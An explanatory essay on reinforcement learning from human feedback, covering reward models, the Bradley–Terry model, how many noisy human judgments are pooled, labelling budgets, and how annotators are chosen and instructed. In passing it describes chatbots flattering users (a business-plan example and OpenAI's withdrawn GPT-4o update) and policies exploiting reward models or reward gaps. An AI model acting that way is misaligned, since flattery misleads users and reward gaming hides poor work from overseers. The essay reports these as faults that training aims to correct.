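# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to use many weak corrections

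## Diffuse corrections and the training method that pools them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't make it do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training, and RLHF is one of the methods they use. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

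Judgments of this kind are hard to interpret as corrections. Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan, however bad. Its developer could collect 30,000 choices between two answers, on all sorts of prompts, from people who click on the better answer and explain nothing. Or the developer could have someone rewrite 80 of the flattering replies to point out what is wrong with each plan. Anyone who reads the 80 rewrites can see what they are for. The 30,000 choices contain the same lesson only if enough people saw flattery and disliked it, and even then it is mixed with their other preferences, such as those about length, tone, accuracy and spelling.

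Both quantities are realistic, though the real cases are less tidy than the invented one. Ouyang's team at OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of four contains six pairs, so the comparisons must have run into the hundreds of thousands. The figure of 80 comes from *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), which describes changing how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects by training it on 80 answers from a professional writer. Only ten of those answers targeted categories where the model had done badly. The other 70 dealt with broad topics such as history, science and government policy, so the set covered much more than one fault.

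An *evaluator* is a person whose judgment of a model's answers is used in training, whether a paid annotator, an expert or a user who presses a thumbs-down button. A *diffuse corrective signal* is a large number of these judgments, spread over many prompts and people. Each judgment is weak and noisy, and gives no indication of exactly what was wrong. A *targeted correction* is an example, rewrite or rule that someone wrote to fix one specific fault.

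Each correction is weak. A choice between two answers is a single yes or no, and two of Ouyang's contractors judging the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The winning answer may also be poor. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that it is often just the less bad of the answers shown. But the judgments are easy to make, and Lambert also says that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

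### The pipeline in outline

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate their users' requests with prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". This prompt can serve as an example for following the method step by step.

The model that answers prompts is called the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for the results. For a language model, the policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy has usually been trained beyond raw text prediction before RLHF starts. Ouyang's contractors first wrote answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).

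The policy now writes several answers to the career question, and an evaluator ranks them. Ouyang's contractors had to work out what the user probably wanted, skip the prompt if they couldn't tell, and consider truthfulness and possible harm as well as helpfulness. The ranking records only the order they chose. If the second answer beat the fourth because the fourth was condescending, that reason is lost.

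The next step is to train a *reward model* on evaluators' judgments so that it can score any answer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, which produces words, and having the model output a single number instead. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. The difference between two scores is assumed to determine how likely an evaluator is to prefer one answer to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). This step pools about 40 people's verdicts on tens of thousands of unrelated prompts by fitting one scoring function to all of them, and that function then scores answers nobody has judged.

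The reinforcement learning step needs no evaluators, and Ouyang's team ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from which this training started, called the *reference model*. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model. In InstructGPT, the reference model came from supervised fine-tuning.

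The cycle can then repeat. The new policy's answers differ from the old one's, so evaluators judge a new batch and the developers fit a new reward model. Judgments of answers from the current version of the model are called *on-policy data*. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term a little loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Practice also follows the cycle less strictly than the diagram suggests. Most of Ouyang's comparisons were of answers from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller part came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

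*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of the role of annotators, Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps: ranking the outputs, merging the rankings where several people judged the same output, building the reward model, and training against it. Coyne observes that DPO drops the last two. Evaluators do the same work with either method. DPO uses the diffuse signal differently, but it does not settle whether the signal is good.

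### What made comparisons attractive, 2017 to 2022

The method predates chatbots, and its first notable success was a simulated robot doing backflips. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a video game supplies as points. Nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people who wrote it. A person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a body with many joints and no human shape, but can still recognise the movement on sight. The remaining obstacle was human time, because a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade in full.

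"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had people judge a small sample of a system's behavior and used their choices to train a reward model, which scored the rest. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. For the simulated robots, 700 choices per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which got 5,500 choices each. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human choices beat training on the game's own score, but on Qbert the system never got past the first level. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 choices and less than an hour. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage,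 compared with about $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. On the robot tasks, a reward learned from comparisons also worked much better than one learned from numerical scores; on the Atari games, neither was consistently ahead. The same experiments showed why the cycle has to repeat. When they gathered all the judgments at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

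For summaries, by contrast, demonstrations were plentiful, since Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary, and a model can learn to imitate those. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of mistake, and pushes the model to reproduce careless summaries along with careful ones. Earlier research had also found that ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the overlap between a summary and a reference text, tracked human judgment poorly. So the team asked people which of two summaries was better, 64,832 times, sending the comparisons out in large batches and retraining on everything collected so far. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written, a better result than imitating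 those summaries could be expected to produce.

Instruction following was difficult because it covers such a broad range of tasks. Researchers already had large public collections of language tasks with known answers, but these favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, which can have no answer key, but an evaluator can still compare two bedtime stories without one. The method became famous because evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have matched the stated preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them,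 not any broader notion of human values.

In all three cases, people could recognise a better result but could not write down what made it better in a form that a computer could score. The argument for comparisons is much weaker where that condition fails.

### Whether RLHF is still the standard method

Coyne calls RLHF "currently the dominant technique" for turning a text predictor into a system that fits human goals, with DPO becoming more popular. Such descriptions are common but deserve some suspicion, because there are now alternatives to having people compare answers. In *AI feedback*, a language model chooses between two answers. With a *rubric*, a person or a model grades the answer against a written list of criteria. When a task has a *checkable* result, a program can test whether the sum is right or the code runs.

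*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest plain description of this training from a large developer. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model too eager to please. The company first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave), safe, and liked by users. Only the last is clearly about human preference. A program could check correctness, and a rubric seems suited to judging consistency with the specification, but OpenAI does not say who or what does the grading. It also mentions a "primary reward signal" without saying what that signal consists of.

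Anthropic's documents are more recent and give less detail. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, describes post-training aimed at the values in Anthropic's "constitution", a document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It also says that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, says that chats may be used in training when users give feedback through the thumbs buttons, and confirms the use of text generated by other models. Evidently, people still choose between answers for Anthropic and preferences still enter its reinforcement learning, but the summary does not describe the preference data as human, and some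 of it may well have come from a model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names three kinds of post-training data: instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google gives the same list in its July 2026 training summary for Gemini and again for Gemma 4, which suggests stock wording more than a description of any particular model. The list names reinforcement learning data and human-preference data side by side, so it is unclear from the list whether Google uses the preferences to train a reward model, in a method like DPO, or in some other way. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's grading of developers' openness, gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

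Outside the large companies, cost strongly influences which kind of feedback teams use. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human preference data can take hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that many teams new to RLHF avoid this expense by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. He also describes a hybrid approach for mathematics, in which a developer builds preference pairs automatically by marking a correct solution as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. Training on these pairs works as before, but no evaluator is needed.

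It is fair to call RLHF "standard" if that means large developers still collect human preferences or reactions and train on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report doing this for models of 2025 or 2026. "Dominant" is harder to defend, because none of their documents gives the amount of human preference data or its weight relative to other signals. Lambert, who follows the subject closely, says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so any percentage from an outsider is a guess.

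## Why many weak judgments can be pooled into one reward

In Ouyang et al.'s work on InstructGPT, contractors disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs they judged, but their rankings still produced a reward model good enough to train InstructGPT. This worked partly because people's mistakes tend to cancel out when several of them judge the same thing, as in a vote. The more important reason in RLHF is that a reward model applies what it learns from one pair of answers to other pairs.

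### Votes on one pair of answers

Suppose that one of two answers is better, that each evaluator picks it 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With three evaluators, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 evaluators, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

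Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, a study of cheap labels from online workers, give the general formula. If an odd number n of people vote and each is right with probability p, then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k of the voters are right. Extra votes matter most when the evaluators are mediocre. Three people who are each right 90% of the time already reach 97% together, so eight more can add very little. Below 50% the arithmetic works in reverse: if each evaluator is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

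Evaluators also differ in skill, so a majority vote can be less accurate than the best evaluator. If three evaluators are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, and a developer who knew which evaluator was best should ignore the other two. If they are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, the majority is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. Sheng and colleagues calculate how much evaluators' accuracy can vary before voting stops helping.

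The figure of 60% is lower than the InstructGPT data suggest. Two people who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 60% accuracy, that is 52%. The 73% agreement among Ouyang's contractors corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, if every pair had a right answer and all pairs were equally hard. In practice, some pairs are closer than others and some disagreement is a matter of taste, so 84% is a rough guide at best.

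Voting is also an inefficient way to train a reward model. It uses 101 verdicts on one pair of answers to one prompt, when users will send millions of other prompts. And it ignores the margin, since 51 votes to 50 gives the same winner as 101 to 0.

### From a split vote to a difference in score

A reward model can keep the margin. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers one to the other. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

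P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Researchers still commonly start from this assumption, as Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. It treats error differently from the voting example, where evaluators had a fixed accuracy of 60% whatever they were looking at. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators are close to guessing when two answers are nearly equal and close to unanimous when one is far better.

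Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each judgment, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the evaluator actually made:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d))), where d is now the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score

The loss is near zero if the reward model gave that choice a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all judgments, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

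Suppose 100 evaluators compare answers A and B, and 60 of them choose A. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the average loss is 0.693. If it scores A higher by 2, the average loss rises to 0.927, because the model then gives a low probability to B, which 40 evaluators chose. The loss is lowest, about 0.673, when the predicted probability of choosing A matches the observed share of 60%. This happens when the model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

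Looking at how each verdict changes the difference during training gives the same result. A verdict for A pushes the difference up in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of A, and a verdict for B pushes it down in proportion to that probability, so more surprising verdicts have a larger effect. When the predicted probability of A is 0.6, the 60 verdicts for A each push up by 0.4 and the 40 verdicts for B each push down by 0.6. The pushes total 24 in each direction, so the difference stops moving.

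So the minority's verdicts are useful, even if every one of them was a mistake. A developer who first took a majority vote and recorded only "A won" would remove the downward pushes, and the loss on that pair would keep falling as the difference grew without limit. Sheng and colleagues similarly object that majority voting discards how uncertain the result was. They propose keeping conflicting labels as separate copies of the same example, each with a weight. Training a reward model on every raw verdict does much the same thing.

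The scores also allow predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If evaluators prefer A to B by 60:40 and B to C by 60:40, the two score differences of 0.405 add up to 0.81, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. This saves labour, but it depends on preferences fitting a single scale. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce the pattern.

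A fitted difference of 0.41 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that everyone slightly prefers A but often picks B by mistake. Both cases produce the same split of verdicts, and therefore the same fitted difference.

### How one verdict per pair can be enough

A single verdict on a pair has the same problem as a majority vote, because no opposing verdict limits the gap between the two scores. If the reward model could set each answer's score independently, it would make every winner's lead as large as possible and learn nothing about new answers. But it computes each score from features of the prompt and the answer, and many answers share those features.

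Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features and training only has to find the weights. For a language model, the features can be the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. InstructGPT's training also adjusted the features, so the analysis simplifies what developers do, but it makes it easier to see how the judgments are pooled.

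Suppose the developer of the chatbot that praises every business plan collects 101 different plans, each with one flattering reply and one candid reply, and asks a different person to judge each pair. Each person has a 60% chance of choosing the candid reply, so a single verdict is weak evidence. But if one feature records how flattering a reply is, and the replies differ in no other way that matters, all 101 verdicts help estimate that feature's weight. The chance that most of them favour candour is again about 98%, and the fitted score advantage for the candid reply should be near 0.41. The reward model can then apply the same weight to replies about a new plan. If all 101 people had instead voted on one plan and the developer had learned only which reply won, the result would have applied only to that plan.

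Real replies differ in many ways at once. If the candid replies in this collection were also always longer, the developer could not tell from the verdicts whether people liked candour or length, and more verdicts of the same kind would not help. The developer would need different pairs, such as a short candid reply against a long flattering one. A varied set of prompts provides some of these without anyone planning them, which is one reason to spread judgments widely. A reward model that starts as a language model has already learned a great deal about text, but if none of its features distinguishes flattery from deserved praise, the verdicts about flattery cannot be pooled in this way.

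### What makes the fit accurate

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the fitted weights can be from the true ones, assuming that evaluators really do follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the comparisons cover all the features, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit is

error ≤ C × √((m + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² × n))

where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number of features and C is a constant. The error here is an average over the pairs that evaluators compared. It measures how far the fitted difference in score is typically from the true one.

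The number of comparisons appears under a square root, so halving the limit takes four times as many. The number needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. γ depends on how far apart scores can be, and it gets smaller as that range widens. When one answer is so much better that almost everyone picks it, the verdicts give little indication of whether its score is higher by 5 or by 8. The formula is useful mainly as a guide to proportions. A developer can't use it to calculate how many comparisons to collect, because a large language model has thousands of features and a real reward model is not a simple weighted sum.

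The six pairs in one person's ranking of four answers are not six independent opinions. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right weights as the data grow. But n in their limit for this method is the number of rankings, so the extra pairs do not count as extra data. They also find that, with enough judgments, fitting each ranking as a whole, as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, gives more precise weights from the same data.

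Coverage matters because the error is an average over compared pairs only. If no pair differed in politeness, the weight on politeness could be badly wrong without affecting the error. For a policy trained against the reward, Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the limit by a second quantity, which is small when the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give. They also give an example with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A policy that marks down poorly covered answers does better, and its shortfall shrinks as comparisons accumulate. By the same reasoning, a developer who can choose what to ask should show evaluators pairs that differ in ways the existing data cover badly.

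This limit has no separate term for careless errors, because the Bradley–Terry model attributes all disagreement to the difference in score. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) is a better source on their effect. It studies classification, where each item has a correct label. If every worker makes mistakes at the same rate q, then with two possible labels, one label per item and a large enough dataset, noise multiplies the paper's limit on the error by at most 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is about 1.6 if workers are right 90% of the time, 25 if they are right 60% of the time, and infinite if they are right 50% of the time.

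Error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a 1.6-fold increase in error takes about two and a half times as many labels, and offsetting a 25-fold increase takes 625 times as many. These are worst cases from a proof, so the real penalty may be far smaller. More labels can compensate for noise, but the number needed still rises steeply as evaluators get closer to guessing.

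### Many pairs once or fewer pairs several times

A developer who can pay for 30,000 judgments could collect one on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000 pairs. Researchers who used online crowds to label data had studied this choice for years before it came up in RLHF for chatbots.

Sheng and colleagues ran experiments on 12 data sets with deliberately corrupted labels and found that labelling the same items repeatedly sometimes, but not always, improved the resulting model. When labels were noisy, repeated labelling could be better than labelling new items, even if the new items were free. It had a considerable advantage when preparing an item was expensive, such as when someone had to go out and take a photograph to be labelled. The best approach was usually to request more labels only for items whose labels remained uncertain.

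In RLHF, costs mostly favour judging new pairs of answers over judging old pairs again. Generating two more answers costs very little, and users supply prompts for free. The main expense is paying a person to read both answers, and each additional verdict on an old pair means paying another reader. Judging old pairs again becomes more worthwhile if specialists have to write the prompts, or if the developer has only a few prompts of the kind that matters.

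Khetan and colleagues make the strongest case for labelling each item only once. They train a model on the raw labels, check how often each worker's labels match the model's predictions, and retrain with less weight on labels from workers who often disagree with it. This can identify unreliable workers even when no two people label the same item, as long as each person labels many items. They prove that, with this method, one label per item is the best use of a large fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

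By the rough calculation above, Ouyang's contractors would narrowly pass that test, at about 84%. The evaluators in the 60% example would fail it, and for them the formula gives a better guarantee with three labels per item than with one. But Khetan and colleagues found that one label was often still best with much worse workers than their proof requires. In one experiment on small pictures in ten categories, each simulated worker had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise guessed at random, so the average label was right only about 28% of the time. Their method still had the lowest error with one label per picture. An older method, which did not use the model to check workers, improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. They also tested real labels from workers who had marked which objects appeared in photographs. With a fixed total of 35,000 annotations,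 one per photograph was again best.

These results should be applied to preferences with care. A picture of a dog has a correct label, so a worker who keeps disagreeing with the model is probably careless, but an evaluator who keeps disagreeing about chatbot answers may have different taste. A method that gives careless workers less weight would give that evaluator less weight too. Results also vary with the task. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which deals with marking objects in images, suggests that several annotations per image may help when the images vary a lot and annotators are inconsistent, while one may be enough when images are similar and annotators consistent.

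A developer with a limited budget also has to choose between cheap labels and good ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares ways of dividing a budget between high-quality labels at $1 each and weak ones at 10 cents, on five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that. The prices were arbitrary, so the exact amounts mean little. But in these tasks weak labels were the best choice when money was short and were not worth buying when the developer could afford plenty of good ones, which goes against the idea that weak labels win once there are enough of them.

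### Meta's test of agreement between annotators

The most direct evidence on preferences for chatbot answers comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta project to make AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. The team took a Llama 3.1 model through 15 versions, repeatedly collecting conversations and judgments, training reward models on them, and using the reward models to train the next version.

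Nie and colleagues took pairs of answers from user conversations and had three annotators judge each pair independently. They made three training sets from these judgments. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second contained every judgment, including those that contradicted each other. The third contained each pair once, with the judgment of one annotator chosen at random.

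They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry examples above, while a pairwise model takes both answers as input and predicts which one is better. They tested the models on two sets, one with a single randomly chosen verdict per pair and one with only unanimous verdicts. The table gives the percentage of test verdicts that each model predicted correctly.

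| Training labels | Pointwise, single-verdict test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-verdict test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All verdicts, including conflicts | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

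On the unanimous test, all three pointwise models reached about 71%, up from 66.8% without training. The model trained on one random verdict per pair did as well as the one trained on all three verdicts, with a third as many labels. The pairwise models all scored 72% to 73%. Nie and colleagues do not report sample sizes or margins of error for this experiment, so differences of a few tenths of a point cannot show which training set was best.

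Single verdicts may be even better than the experiment suggests, because it kept the number of pairs the same. A developer with a fixed budget could have spent the other two verdicts on two new pairs. If three evaluators are each right 60% of the time and err independently, all three agree on only 28% of pairs, so a developer who keeps only unanimous verdicts pays for three verdicts on every pair and discards most of the pairs. The unanimous verdicts would still be right only about 77% of the time.

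Noise did much more harm in the test set. On single verdicts, the pointwise models gained at most 1.2 points, and one scored slightly below the baseline. Nie and colleagues conclude that tests with single verdicts are too noisy to tell a trained model from an untrained one. Their conclusion is a little too strong for the pairwise models, which gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the same test, though that is still far less than the five to six points gained on unanimous verdicts.

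Errors in test verdicts make improvements in a reward model look smaller than they are. If test verdicts are right only 60% of the time, a perfect reward model scores 60% and a useless one scores 50%, so a real improvement of ten points appears as two. A larger test set would measure those two points more precisely but would not increase them. Developers therefore have good reason to collect several verdicts for each test comparison, even if they collect only one for each training comparison.

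The unanimous test is biased toward clearer cases, because people agree most easily when one answer is clearly better. The 71% score therefore probably overstates performance on close cases. The annotators were also judging how engaging the answers were, which is a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues warn that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

### What the pooling assumes

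All of these results depend on four assumptions.

Evaluators have to be better than chance on average at judging each quality the reward model is supposed to learn, though this need not hold for every person or every pair. Evaluators may be right 80% of the time about tone but only 45% of the time about whether a legal argument is sound. Collecting more of their verdicts would then make the reward model better at judging tone but more reliably wrong about law, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this.

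For pooling to work, the evaluators' errors have to be independent. Averaging removes random error but not shared error, so if a confident tone misleads everyone in the same way, 101 verdicts are no better than one. Even a small correlation greatly reduces the benefit of adding evaluators. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, an average of 101 verdicts is about as precise as an average of nine independent ones.

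Evaluators also have to apply a shared standard for their judgments to be pooled. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, as if all evaluators were noisily measuring the same quantity. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the model will give short and long answers nearly equal scores, which matches neither group's preference.

Finally, the comparisons have to cover the answers the model will later produce. One of Meta's reward models correctly predicted 72.5% of the verdicts on written-out conversations from September 2024, the newest batch in its training data, but only 57.2% of those from the October batch. Training a policy against a reward model makes poor coverage more dangerous because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a policy that maximizes the score can end up producing bad answers that the reward model overrates.

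## Choosing evaluators and questions, and handling disagreement

Pooling evaluators' judgments assumes that they share a standard, so before hiring anyone, a developer should decide whose standard the reward model should learn. That decision affects how to word the question, how long to make the guidelines, how to check evaluators' work and what to do when they disagree.

### Who judges

Coyne separates three roles for evaluators. In *extension*, they stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every answer. A good evaluator predicts what the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule anyone who guesses wrong. In *evidence*, evaluators supply information that the designers lack, either about a fact, such as whether medical advice is sound, or about what a community believes. In *authority*, evaluators act like a small legislature, whose decision gives the designers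 a reason to change the model even if they think the decision is mistaken.

Each role calls for different people. Extension requires people who can reproduce the designers' judgments. Evidence about medicine requires doctors, while evidence about public opinion requires a sample like a pollster's, whose members need no qualifications. Authority also requires a random or representative sample, and Coyne adds that the developer probably has to consent to the arrangement, which developers seldom do explicitly. Ouyang's contractors fit extension best, since they followed the researchers' instructions.

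*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, also compares building a preference dataset to running a survey. If the developer picks a narrow group of evaluators, or doesn't say how it picked them, their biases can end up in the model.

### What to ask

A comparison records only which answer someone preferred. Ratings also record whether both answers were good or both were poor, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that they preserve differences between people that a forced choice hides. However, Christiano's team found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. The two methods can even produce contradictory results. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the higher number to the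 other. The form of the question can therefore affect which preference a developer records.

Marks on parts of an answer show where a fault is and what kind it is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared such marks with overall preferences on one task, answering factual questions from supplied passages. In the fine-grained version, a worker read one answer per question, marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and any sentence with a false or unverifiable claim, and noted missing information. In the preference version, workers from the same group read four answers per question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed.

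For each question, marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes and paid $1.65, the same as choosing among four answers. The original dataset's creators reported that writing a full answer took about 15 minutes.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. One scored each part of a sentence for relevance, one scored each sentence for accuracy, and one scored the whole answer for completeness. The policy's reward was a weighted sum of the three. The version trained on overall preferences used one reward model, which gave a single score at the end of the answer. The completeness model correctly predicted 70.9% of comparisons about completeness, while the overall model correctly predicted only 57.2% of overall preferences. Overall preferences were evidently hard to learn from about 2,800 questions.

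The results after training were more mixed. Training on overall preferences greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition. Training on marks did better on all three kinds of fault. In a test on 200 questions, judges found the answers from the model trained on marks more complete 39 times and less complete 19 times, with the rest tied. When judges compared overall quality, however, its answers won 61 times and lost 49, a gap that chance could easily produce, so it is unclear whether the marks made the answers better as a whole.

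In a second experiment, feedback worked better when it showed where the problem was, even though the evaluator was the same. Wu's team trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using one automatic toxicity detector in two ways. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the detector scored only the finished text, and to 0.081 when it scored the text after every sentence.

Fine-grained feedback also requires the developer to decide how much each fault matters. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers almost 50% longer, and more accurate and complete. Removing the relevance model led the policy to copy long stretches of the passages. Evaluators who give one overall preference make these trade-offs themselves, usually without saying how. Someone must also list the faults in advance, and a worker using Wu's three categories could not record that an answer was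 condescending.

Rewrites give the most information because they show what the evaluator wanted instead. They probably also take the most time, judging by the 15 minutes for a written answer, and they show only one acceptable answer when there may be several.

### Guidelines and checks

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if evaluators are told only to "choose the more helpful answer", one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can judge consistently and still disagree with the others. The paper recommends breaking such words into narrower criteria with examples, or stating which criterion takes priority.

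More detailed guidelines should raise agreement, but partly by replacing the evaluator's judgment with the designer's. That is the goal when evaluators serve as an extension of the designer, but it defeats the purpose of giving them authority. Coyne shows that a question's wording alone can imply which role the evaluator has. An evaluator asked "Which best fits company policy?" is applying someone else's rules. One asked whether most people would find an answer offensive is giving evidence about a community, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce the answer is making a decision.

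The right quality checks also depend on the evaluators' role. A developer can mix in questions that the designers have already answered and drop evaluators who get them wrong. This measures how well evaluators match the designers, so it suits extension. Agreement between evaluators is a sensible measure for extension or for matters of fact. Coyne considers it inappropriate when evaluators represent a population, because a divided population should produce divided answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, adds that the same person's labels can drift over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

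Other well-known agreement figures are close to the 73% among Ouyang's contractors. A second group, whose judgments the team did not use for training, agreed on about 77% of pairs. In Stiennon's work on summaries, OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These researchers were running the project, so expertise in the task evidently did not remove the disagreement.

Later work has examined agreement in more detail. Wu's workers agreed more about each kind of fault than about overall preference, though they rarely marked exactly the same stretch of text. The paper attributes the higher agreement to more concrete definitions. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, first included only the average of five people's scores, but the individual scores are now available too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared different judgments made by the same person.

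### Slips and answers that are not real opinions

Some disagreement comes from raters' mistakes. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from 75 countries, one participant gave 47 out of 100 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the question, and gave the identical reply 1 another time. The higher score was probably due to inattention. Pooling many ratings can average out most errors like this.

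A second kind of disagreement arises when people have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called these answers *non-attitudes*. A related problem is the *constructed preference*, which people put together on the spot from whatever they notice.

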